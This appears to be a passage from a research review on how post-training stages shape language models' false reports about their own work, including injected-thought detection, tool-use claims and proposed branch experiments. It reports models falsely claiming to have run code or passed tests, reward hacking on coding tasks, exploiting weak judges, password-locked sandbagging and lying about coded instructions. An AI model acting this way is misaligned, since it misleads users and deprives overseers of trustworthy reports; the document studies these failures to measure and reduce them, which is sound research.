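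The subject of the preference pairs made surprisingly little difference. Training on mathematics pairs alone gave a score of +7.8, and training on multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9. Safety pairs had the smallest effect (+3.8), and training on all the other pairs without them still gave +11.5. The researchers say they did not identify the mechanism, and nobody has explained why preferences between answers to mathematics problems should make a model stop claiming to detect thoughts.

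The effect also depended on *β*, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint. Raising *β* from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the OLMo model's score from +14.4 to −0.3. On the Gemma base model, the best DPO run reached only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's post-trained version. Other data or other training must explain the difference. Detecting an injection is also easier than naming the injected concept. After the DPO run that scored +14.4, the OLMo model detected the injection and correctly named the concept in 7.0% of trials with an injection.

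### Whether the models only learned to say no

Developers often train assistants to say that, as AI systems, they have no thoughts or feelings. A model that has learned this will answer "no" when asked about injected thoughts, whatever is happening inside it. Its false positive rate will be zero, but that is not evidence of honesty. Similarly, a model that always denies running code will never falsely claim to have run it.

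Blanket denial cannot explain all of the results. A model that always denied injections would score zero, so blanket denial could account for the OLMo model's rise from −11.5 to 0 but not for the further rise to +14.4. It also could not explain why the post-trained Gemma still reported 38.2% of the injections.

Denial seems to explain why the models miss so many injections. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity whose removal makes a model stop refusing requests. Removing it from the post-trained Gemma raised the detection rate for a weaker injection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes this as unlocking an ability that refusal training had suppressed.

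The change could also be one of willingness alone. The measure *d′*, which Kou and colleagues used for the word "wait", describes how well a model tells two cases apart. A companion measure, the criterion, describes how reluctant it is to say yes:

*c* = −½ [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false positive rate)]

With the refusal direction removed, *d′* is 1.81 and *c* is 0.55. The unmodified model's *d′* can't be calculated exactly because it made no false claims. If its true false positive rate were 0.1%, too low to show up in a modest number of trials, *d′* would be 1.85 and *c* would be 2.16. On that assumption, the two versions are about equally good at telling the cases apart, but the unmodified one has a much higher threshold for making a claim.

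*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tests the denial objection on the OLMo 3.1 32B checkpoints, using random disturbances instead of concept vectors. The base model answered at chance. The model said "yes" more often after SFT and less often after DPO. The share of "yes" answers fell even more after DPO on questions that had no correct answer. DPO had therefore taught the model to answer "no" whenever a question had no clear answer, rather than to deny disturbances specifically. It did not make the model worse at telling the cases apart. RLVR lowered the share of "yes" answers a little further.

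Gemma's internal activity fits this account. The researchers found "gate" features that push the model towards "no", and an injection suppresses them. When the researchers kept the main gate features at their no-injection level during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. So "no" is the model's default answer, and evidence from its own activity can override it. The pattern was much weaker in the base model, which suggests that post-training built most of this mechanism.

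A model that defaults to "no" can also make false reports, by denying an injection that did occur. The post-trained Gemma failed to report about 62% of the injections at its best setting. The base model missed about 60%, though, so the false claims disappeared without many more false denials.

### Training that brings false claims back

Post-training does not always remove these claims. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions of the Claude models, which Anthropic trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some of these versions had high false positive rates. The helpful-only Claude Opus 4 claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected, most often about apples and elephants. Each helpful-only version shares its base model with a released version, so the difference in their false positive rates must come from post-training.

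Other helpful-only models, including Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku, detected injections much more often than they falsely reported them. Some did better than the released versions, which tended to avoid the exercise. Training against refusals can therefore reveal real detections in one model and produce false ones in another. Lindsey warns that the Claude models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

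*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports training five post-trained models on sets of about 1,000 preference pairs each, all with the same method. In one set, the chosen answers affirmed that the model had internal states and the rejected ones denied it. This set raised the detection rate in most models and left false positives near zero. In another set, the chosen answers expressed surprise, awe or delight and the rejected ones were flat but competent. This set sharply increased false positives. A preference for tentative answers over firm ones had no effect.

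The emotional pairs made models claim injected thoughts more often without needing to mention such thoughts, which is close to what the judge view predicts. If people or reward models prefer answers in a lively first-person voice, training may increase false claims of inner events as a side effect, even though nobody prefers the claims themselves. The same design could test whether a preference for a diligent voice also increases false claims of having tested code, which is still an open question.

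### Remembering what the prompt contained

A model that claims to remember something needs to retrieve it correctly. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured this with prompts that assign a one-word task to each of several items, add a block of distracting text, and then ask for one item's task. The assignments are random in each trial, so the model cannot answer from general knowledge. A coding agent faces a similar problem when it must track which subtask belongs to which file.

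The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the right task from a model's internal activity. The table shows both results for OLMo 2 7B.

| Checkpoint | Wrong answers in 400 trials | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 194 | 0.787 |
| SFT | 58 | 0.953 |
| DPO | 49 | about the same |
| Final, after RLVR | 48 | about the same |

Nearly all of the improvement came at SFT, which did not help the model notice injected thoughts. Probes also identified the right task more accurately from the model's activity after SFT, which suggests that SFT changed more than the form of the answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that comparing released checkpoints cannot isolate the effect of a training objective, and that these results come from one model family.

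Recall worsened during reinforcement learning in a different model, OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero-Code, which its developers trained directly from a base model with a reward for correct code. Over 2,400 steps, its accuracy on lists of ten items fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a probe retrained at each checkpoint showed no trend. This may mean that the model's activations still represented the right task but the model chose it less often.

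The evidence for that interpretation is thin. With 300 trials per checkpoint, the fall in accuracy is only about twice its standard error. In the same paper, the accuracy of a retrained probe fell from 0.864 to 0.792 during training on a coding reward, so some of the information may have become harder to read. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that a probe without a significant trend does not prove that the information stayed constant. They have not released the raw data for these post-training comparisons.

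These trials measure failures of recall, not false claims to remember. The model names the wrong task without saying that it remembers anything, and the scoring compares only the candidate tasks, so the model can't answer "I don't know." To measure false memories like those in *OP-Bench*, researchers could ask about an item that was never on the list and count how often the model names a task anyway. A model could improve on listed items and still get worse on unlisted ones if post-training taught it always to give an answer.

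Lindsey came closer to testing what models report about their own past actions. He forced Claude Opus 4.1 to answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident, which was correct. But if Lindsey had added the vector for bread to the model's internal activity before the forced word, the model more often claimed the word as its own, and it sometimes made up a reason for thinking of bread. The model's account therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, and changing that activity could make the account false. Lindsey compared Claude models with each other, so the results do not show which stage of training gave them this ability.

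### Truths that a probe can read

Post-training might increase false reports by damaging a model's internal distinction between true and false statements. Base models already have this distinction for simple facts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) trained probes on pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as whether Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. Probe error (1 − AUROC) is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen false statement above a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labelled examples, the error for Qwen2.5 base models fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. These results do not show whether post-training damages the distinction. Even if it stays intact for facts, it may not extend to sources, as Naboulsi's classifier showed.

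Post-training can also change how well a model's answers reflect what it represents. *Represented but misread* compares how well models' answers to a question about a text separated the two cases before and after post-training. This separation, measured as *d′*, fell significantly in six of 18 comparisons, and all six involved textbook summaries or newspaper segments. The largest fall was 0.95, for Gemma 3 12B. On short chats, OLMo 2 seemed to improve by 0.35, but this result was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

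Three of the six falls disappeared when the researchers changed the wording or put the question before the text. For OLMo 2 on textbook summaries, a fall of 0.32 became a rise of 0.18. So post-training can make a model's answers less accurate about something it still represents, but testing with a single prompt isn't enough to establish whether accuracy rose or fell.

### Does the direction depend on the kind of claim?

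Taken at face value, the results suggest that post-training improves models' reports of what they noticed and remembered but worsens their reports of what they executed. DPO nearly eliminated false claims of noticing in OLMo 3.1, and SFT greatly improved recall in OLMo 2. Yin and colleagues found that outcome reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5 far more likely to act as though it had a tool it lacked.

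One reason to expect such a difference is that the claims depend on different evidence. An injected vector is in the model's activity, and an assigned task is in its prompt. A program that never ran leaves no result, so the model has to notice that one is missing. But half of the injected-thought trials had no injected vector to find, and post-trained models handled those best.

Also, no study has measured all three kinds of claim in the same checkpoint series. The results for noticing and remembering come from different OLMo models, and those for tools come from further training of a small Qwen model that was already an assistant. The training stages differ too, so an apparent effect of the kind of claim could be an effect of DPO compared with reinforcement learning.

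There is also good evidence that the kind of claim does not by itself determine whether post-training adds or removes false reports. For two kinds of claim, the direction changed with what the training rewarded. False claims of noticing fell after ordinary DPO, rose after DPO on emotional answers, and were common in some helpful-only models. False claims about tools rose under outcome rewards and fell again when Yin and colleagues used DPO on pairs that favoured admitting a tool was missing.

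The effect of post-training may depend more on what the user asks for than on the kind of claim. In the injected-thought test, "No, I don't detect anything" is an acceptable answer. But a user who asks a model to look up a restaurant's address wants the address, and a model that admits it has no tool leaves the request unfulfilled. Post-training rewards models for fulfilling requests, so it could reduce false claims where "no" is a good answer and increase them where only a result would satisfy the user. Invented citations fit this pattern, because asking for sources made post-trained models fabricate more. O1's false claims of an exhaustive search in Halstead and Westover's tests also fit, because the user had ordered the search. The altered summaries that Zahraei and colleagues studied do not fit, because a faithful summary would have fulfilled the request.

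Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing one kind of claim, that the model ran code, with two prompts. In separate sessions, they would give each prompt to an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint that followed it. One prompt would ask, "Did you run the code?", when neither checkpoint had done so. The other would tell the model to run the code and give the output, without providing a tool. If the kind of claim determines whether DPO adds or removes false claims, DPO should change their rate in the same direction under both prompts. If the request determines this, DPO could reduce false claims in answer to the question and increase them in answer to the instruction.

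## Experiments that separate imitation from incentive

If an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint that followed it differ in how often they make false reports, the comparison does not show why, because developers change several things between the two. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used different prompts and answers at each stage as well as a different loss. If false reports became more common after DPO, the new answers might have contained more claims of work, in which case further SFT on those answers would have had the same effect. DPO also starts from a model that SFT has already shaped. To separate these causes, researchers have to train models themselves and change one thing at a time.

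### What one stage inherits from another

The effect of a training stage can depend heavily on the stage before it. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images two tools, one for enlarging part of an image and one for running Python code. They fine-tuned three copies of the model on 2,000 examples each. The examples that used tools contained one call in the first set, two or three in the second and at least four in the third. They then trained all three copies with the same reinforcement learning, on the same questions in the same order, rewarding only correct final answers.

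| Tool calls per SFT example | Answers that use a tool, after SFT (%) | Answers that use a tool, after RL (%) | Accuracy after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7 | 75.0 | 67.7 |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5 | 20.8 | 67.7 |
| 4 or more | 50.6 | 5.4 | 66.2 |

Reinforcement learning slightly increased tool use in the first copy but almost eliminated it in the third, so a researcher who saw only one copy could misjudge how this stage affects tool use. The final accuracies were too similar to reveal the difference. Hu and colleagues suspect that the first copy used its tools more sensibly because its examples contained more reasoning before each call, an average of 623 tokens compared with 161 in the third set. They counted real tool calls, not reports of them, but the effect of a training stage on reports could also depend on earlier training.

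### Branches from one checkpoint

A better experiment would start several training runs, or branches, from the same SFT checkpoint and give them the same prompts. The researchers would first collect two answers to each prompt and have a judge who sees only the answers choose the better one. They would then train five branches from the SFT checkpoint and a sixth from the base model:

- SFT on the preferred answers.
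- DPO on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- Reinforcement learning with a blind judge, a reward model that has learned from the pairs and reads only the final answer.
- Reinforcement learning with an informed judge, which adds to the same reward a penalty for every false process report, found by comparing the answer with the execution record.
- Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward from a program.
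- Reinforcement learning with that outcome reward directly from the base model, without SFT.

The table gives the change in false process reports that each view would predict if it were the whole explanation.

| Branch | Imitation | Judges who cannot see the work | Outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred answers | Moves towards the rate in those answers | Small rise, because the judge chose the answers | Little change |
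| DPO on the pairs | About the same as SFT | Larger rise than with SFT | Little change |
| Blind judge | Little change | Large rise | Little change |
| Informed judge | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Outcome reward | Little change | Little change | Rise along with the task score |
| Outcome reward from the base model | Stays near the base model's rate | Stays near the base model's rate | Rise along with the task score |

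All three views predict that false reports will fall with the informed judge, because the reward then penalises them directly, so this branch is useful mainly for comparison with the blind judge. With the blind judge, false reports should rise if judges' ignorance of the work causes them, and stay at about their starting rate if imitation does.

The comparison between SFT and DPO depends on how often the preferred and rejected answers contain unsupported claims. Suppose 40% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones include an unsupported claim of having run code. SFT on the preferred answers should move the model towards a rate of 40%, while DPO also gives it an incentive to exceed that rate. If both figures were 40%, DPO would not create this incentive. The researchers should therefore count these claims in both sets of answers before training.

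A rate above 40% would not by itself rule out imitation, because SFT can make a behaviour more common than it is in the training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, researchers trained models on mixtures of two groups' survey answers, and after SFT alone the models favoured the majority answer more strongly than the data did. The rate after DPO should therefore be compared with the rate in the SFT branch, not with the share of claims in the data. The experiment on injected thoughts in OLMo 3.1 made this kind of comparison, but for claims of noticing, not claims of work.

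For the outcome reward, Hu and colleagues derive a formula that makes the prediction more exact. Take one problem, and let *I* be the share of attempts that use a tool, *C* the success rate of those attempts and *D* the success rate of the others. The average success rate is

*A* = *IC* + (1 − *I*)*D*

In their simplified account of training, the probability of each attempt grows in proportion to its reward minus *A*. Attempts that use a tool earn *C* on average, so their share changes at the rate

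*I*(*C* − *A*) = *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*)

The same algebra applies if *I* is the share of attempts that contain a false claim of having run code. The share grows when *C* exceeds *D*, as in the earlier example of eight attempts, and shrinks when *D* exceeds *C*. It stays at zero if the model never makes the claim. The formula treats each problem separately, so it leaves out habits that spread from one kind of problem to another.

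*C* can also exceed *D* even if the claim itself doesn't help. A model might say that it verified a solution mainly when the solution is good. As training makes good solutions more common, it would then make these claims more common too. To detect this, researchers could have each checkpoint write the final report for the same set of finished solutions. A change in the claims would then reflect a change in reporting rather than in the quality of the work.

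The base-model branch removes the SFT stage's example answers, but not what the base model learned from chatbot text in pretraining. If false reports increased in this branch, that would show that outcome rewards can make them more common without an SFT stage. The absence of an increase would be harder to interpret, because if the base model almost never reports work, there are few reports for the reward to reinforce.

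Researchers also need a common measure of how far training has gone in each branch. Yin and colleagues' comparison of training with and without written reasoning, the closest precedent, lacked one. Saving checkpoints frequently would let researchers compare branches at the same task score or at the same KL divergence from the starting checkpoint.

Published work suggests that academic groups have enough computing power to run such an experiment. *WildTrace* (2026) describes rerunning SFT, DPO and GRPO on OLMo 3 models with the institute's open data. The DPO run used eight GPUs, and Hu and colleagues used two for each of their runs. All of these runs took a tiny fraction of the computation that pretraining requires.

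Some evidence also suggests that an informed reward would work. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes using DPO on 2,000 mathematics and science tasks to stop the model from calling tools that the prompt did not provide. These calls became less common, but the developers left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable results. The choice of algorithm seems to have mattered less than whether training discouraged these calls, although calling a missing tool is not in itself a false report.

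### Tasks with a known record

The tasks should cover checking, remembering and executing, and each should be run with a working tool, with no tool, and with a tool that fails. Researchers can then write down before each run which reports would be true.

| Task | Tool works | Tool absent | Tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a file contains a given setting | The search returns the setting | The model has no access to files | The search returns an error |
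| Recall what the user chose in last week's session | The memory store returns the choice | The model has no memory store | The lookup returns nothing |
| Run a script and report its output | The script finishes | The model cannot run code | The script crashes before it prints anything |

The model must not be able to find the answer in the prompt or guess it. Otherwise it could do the work without the tool, and the record would not show whether it had done the work. For example, a script could print a new random number in each session. The setting and the user's choice should also vary randomly between sessions.

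Sessions with a working tool are needed to distinguish better reporting from a general reluctance to claim anything. When the tool fails, a model can truthfully write that it tried to run the script, but not that the script worked.

Alongside the reporting rate and the false share of reports, the researchers would measure how often each checkpoint denies work that it did. This rate matters most in the informed-judge branch. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. A reward that penalised only false claims of success could therefore teach a model that admitting failure is always safe, and the model might start to report failures that never happened.

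The record must also include the state of the files at each run. In four of the unsupported reports in *AgentSWE*, the agent said that code worked or had passed verification, but it had never run the final version of that code, or of the part in question. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. A log of commands alone would show several successful runs and seem to support the report, just as a log of browser calls alone would hide calculator hacking. Storing a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents, would reveal the difference.

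Most of the false claims that Yang and colleagues studied overstated the success of real work, so the researchers should score "I ran the tests" separately from "the bug is fixed". Both can be false process reports, but a reward could affect them differently because a judge may give little credit for the first and a great deal for the second.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose one checkpoint makes false reports in 10% of sessions and another in 15%. By chance, a small test could easily miss this difference or find it in the wrong direction. A common standard is to require an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With separate prompts for each checkpoint, the number of prompts per checkpoint is

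*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference, so telling 10% from 12.5% takes almost four times as many prompts.

The 680 prompts must be independent. Ten versions of one prompt with different file names tend to produce similar reports, so they provide less information than ten different tasks. If the correlation within each group of ten is 0.1, the required number of prompts rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 1,300. Sampling more answers to the same prompts does not solve this problem.

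Giving both checkpoints the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose both checkpoints make a false report on 7% of prompts, only the first does on another 3%, and only the second does on another 8%. Their rates are still 10% and 15%, but only the 11% of prompts on which they differ affect the comparison, and about 340 prompts are enough. If the two checkpoints' errors were unrelated, using the same prompts would save nothing.

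These figures apply to the share of all sessions that contain a false report. To compare the share of reports that are false, researchers need about 680 reports from each checkpoint. If a checkpoint reports work in 5% of its answers, collecting 680 reports would take 13,600 prompts. Testing all nine combinations of task and tool separately would take 6,120 prompts per checkpoint (9 × 680), which is feasible because the researchers set up the sessions and software can do much of the scoring.

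### Variation between training seeds

More prompts measure a particular checkpoint more precisely, but they do not show whether another run of the same training would give the same result. Training depends on a random seed, a number that determines such things as the order of the examples. Suppose the true rate of false reports varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. With *k* runs per branch, seeds alone give the difference between two branches a standard error of

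3 × √(2/*k*) points

This is 4.2 points with one run per branch, 2.4 with three and 1.5 with eight. With one run each, a difference of 5 points could easily be due to the seeds, however many prompts the researchers used.

Variation between seeds can be much larger in reinforcement learning. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes training models to write code while penalising suspected cheating, identified by either a detector or the model's self-report. After 120 steps, the share of solutions that passed honestly was 3%, 40% and 27% in three detector runs with different seeds. Later in training, this share averaged 4.7 percentage points higher in the detector runs than in the self-report runs. But with seven pairs of runs, the interval for the difference ran from −1.9 to 11.4 points, so the true difference could be zero.

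The random seed of pretraining matters too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals by 150 small models. Prompt-by-prompt results correlated at 0.984 between models that differed only in their post-training seed, but at 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Branches from one checkpoint share a pretraining run, so this variation cannot explain a difference between them. The result might still hold only for that base model, so repeating the experiment on a second one would be a useful check.

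### The order of the stages

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* is a practical example of how to study the order of training stages. The researchers trained the base versions of Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. They built eleven versions of the training data, in which one group's opinions made up from 0% to 100% of the answers, in steps of 10%. In most runs this share varied only in the final stage, so a preference in the finished model came mainly from that stage.

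All five training paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data. The effect was strong when training ended with SFT or DPO, and weakest when SFT and DPO came before GRPO. Reversing the last two stages changed the result, so the model's behaviour depended on the order of the stages as well as their content. The exaggeration persisted with other random seeds and prompt wordings. A study of process reports could use the same paths and vary the share of training answers that claim work without evidence.

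The researchers suggest that GRPO had less effect after DPO because DPO had made the models' answers more uniform. Similar attempts earn similar rewards, so they give GRPO little training signal. The formula from Hu and colleagues also predicts a smaller effect, because its factor *I*(1 − *I*) is 0.25 when half of the attempts contain a behaviour but about 0.02 when 98% do. The same reward advantage therefore changes the rate about 13 times more slowly at 98% than at 50%.

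Tülu 3's RLVR stage barely changed the rates of fabricated citations and altered summaries, possibly in part because it came after DPO. Running RLVR directly from the SFT checkpoint would test this. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) is a second precedent for experiments that change one stage or the order of stages and keep everything else fixed.

The same survey experiments tested whether later training removes a learned preference. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced answers brought every starting checkpoint back to neutral, while DPO on balanced answers left most of the preference in place. If process reports behave the same way, a high rate of false reports after DPO could be left over from SFT. However, opinions on survey questions are only a distant proxy for claims about work.

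### The last part of pretraining

Two SFT checkpoints can make false reports equally often and still respond differently to later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) showed this for refusals of harmful requests in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or discussions of unsafe requests. They then gave all the copies the same SFT and DPO.

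After SFT, the web-text and safety-text copies refused at almost the same rate. DPO then lowered the web-text copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0. With reinforcement learning on arithmetic instead of DPO, the rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points, although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well. Most of the protection disappeared when web text followed the safety text.

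The effect depended on the size of this final portion relative to all earlier training. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equaled about 1% of earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about 0.5 points at 0.0125%. Developers' own mid-training can be large enough to matter. The mid-training data for OLMo 2 32B amount to about 0.7% of its pretraining data, even excluding sources that appear in both. OLMo 3's mid-training includes written-out reasoning, so its SFT checkpoint could respond to later rewards differently from Tülu 3's even if the two made false reports equally often.

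This problem affects comparisons between model families more than comparisons between branches, which share the same pretraining. The base-model branch has a different problem because it has never learned the chat format. Researchers should test every branch both in the format it was trained on and in one plain format that all the branches can use.

### Tracing phrases to the training data

Researchers can also search the training data of open models for the words of a false report. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that does this. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining, mid-training and post-training.

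The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long ones with rare words. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents, then ranks the documents by similarity to the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted the data in advance, so the software can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary.

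For process reports, the number of matches in each stage would be more informative than the ten documents. Post-training data make up only 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens. Suppose "I ran this code and it works" appeared 10,000 times in the pretraining data and 1,000 times in the post-training data. Pretraining would supply most of the matches, but the phrase would be nearly 300 times more frequent per token in the post-training data. Matches in preference data also need to be checked for whether they come from chosen or rejected answers, because DPO pushes the model away from a phrase that appears mainly in rejected ones.

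Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the phrase. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches into one highlighted passage, which may not appear anywhere in the data. For example, it could highlight "I ran the tests and they all pass" after finding "I ran the tests" in one document and "the tests and they all pass" in another, even if neither contains the full claim.

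Small changes in wording can hide a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a method based on approximate matches, because each new name broke the passage into short, common fragments. A false report that mentions the user's own file names would cause the same problem.

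Tracing also explains a model's wording better than its choice to make a claim. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B and found 86% of the matching tokens in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. Decisions are short, so they would contain few matches in any case. Still, finding the source of "all tests pass" would not explain why a model wrote it after a failed run. Tracing is most useful for choosing which examples to remove before retraining, as Murray and colleagues did with the phrase "I hope it is correct."

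### Whether a model can give a true account

Researchers can also test whether a model that makes a false report could have given a true one. In many cases the model seems to have the information it needs. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes 467 episodes in which agents cheated on coding tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification. In 454 of them (97%), two judges agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in its written reasoning. Models varied widely in what they then told the user, so missing information alone cannot explain the misleading reports.

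OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it did not follow an instruction.

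One of the published examples is close to a false process report. A user asked for a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" after a first sentence of 11 words, which gave the impression of an exact count. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not followed the instruction and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

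Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 22% if the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, but only about 7% if it broke them in 60%. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confess to genuine confusion.

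In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, which became worse according to a stronger judge. Its confessions were trained with the same weak judge but became more accurate. This is evidence against a simple version of the judge view, in which any judge who cannot check the facts encourages false claims. A false claim can help the main answer earn credit, because that answer is graded on seeming correct and complete. A confession earns no credit for success, and a true account is usually easier to write than a convincing false one. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with little data and computation. The experiment does not separately measure reports of checking or running code.

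*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of making Anthropic's Claude models more honest. It used five situations in which a model states things it appears to know are false. Two of them put the released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under pressure from the prompt, and the other three used models that researchers had trained to lie about or conceal something. In the situation closest to a process report, a model obeys a coded instruction and then denies knowing about it.

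The researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated examples of honest answers to prompts that encourage deception. Average honesty across the five situations rose from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%. The training contained no correct answers for the test questions, so the models must already have had much of the information. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on ordinary code, instructions and web text, to check whether any further training would make the models lose the ability to lie, but honesty training worked clearly better.

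A model can also admit to errors it did not make. One of the trained models gave wrong answers to mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. When a simulated user questioned its solutions, the model called 77% of its wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones. In the *HACKTRACE* experiments, scores based on the model's self-report also flagged many honest solutions as suspicious. A test of process reports should therefore check for accurate accounts of work the model did as well as work it did not do.

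If the model gives a true account under these conditions, the false report did not come from a lack of information. Each view can accommodate that result:

- On the imitation view, a request for honesty leads the model to copy a different kind of text, such as an admission instead of a progress report.
- On the judge view, a reward for honesty removes the advantage that an impressive claim had.
- On the outcome view, the model no longer needs to produce a result, so it has no reason to invent one.

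A failure could be more informative. If the model still could not give a true account after honesty training, even with the log in its context, it might be unable to use the log. In that case, no change in the reward for reports would be enough.

Success does not identify the training stage either, because researchers apply these methods to a finished model. Honesty training could correct a habit from pretraining or from DPO. To connect the result to a stage, researchers could give the same honesty training to a copy of each checkpoint. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a convenient method, which stores the honest behaviour in a small set of additional weights. Researchers can switch these weights off, so the original checkpoint and its ordinary reports remain unchanged.

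Suppose an SFT checkpoint makes false reports in 30% of sessions normally and 28% with the honest weights switched on, and that after DPO the figures are 50% and 28%. The model could still report truthfully as often as before, but did so less often in ordinary use. This would show that the new false reports arose during DPO and that a loss of information did not cause them. The SFT branch on the same preferred answers would still be needed to show whether the model had copied the additional claims or learned that they were rewarded.
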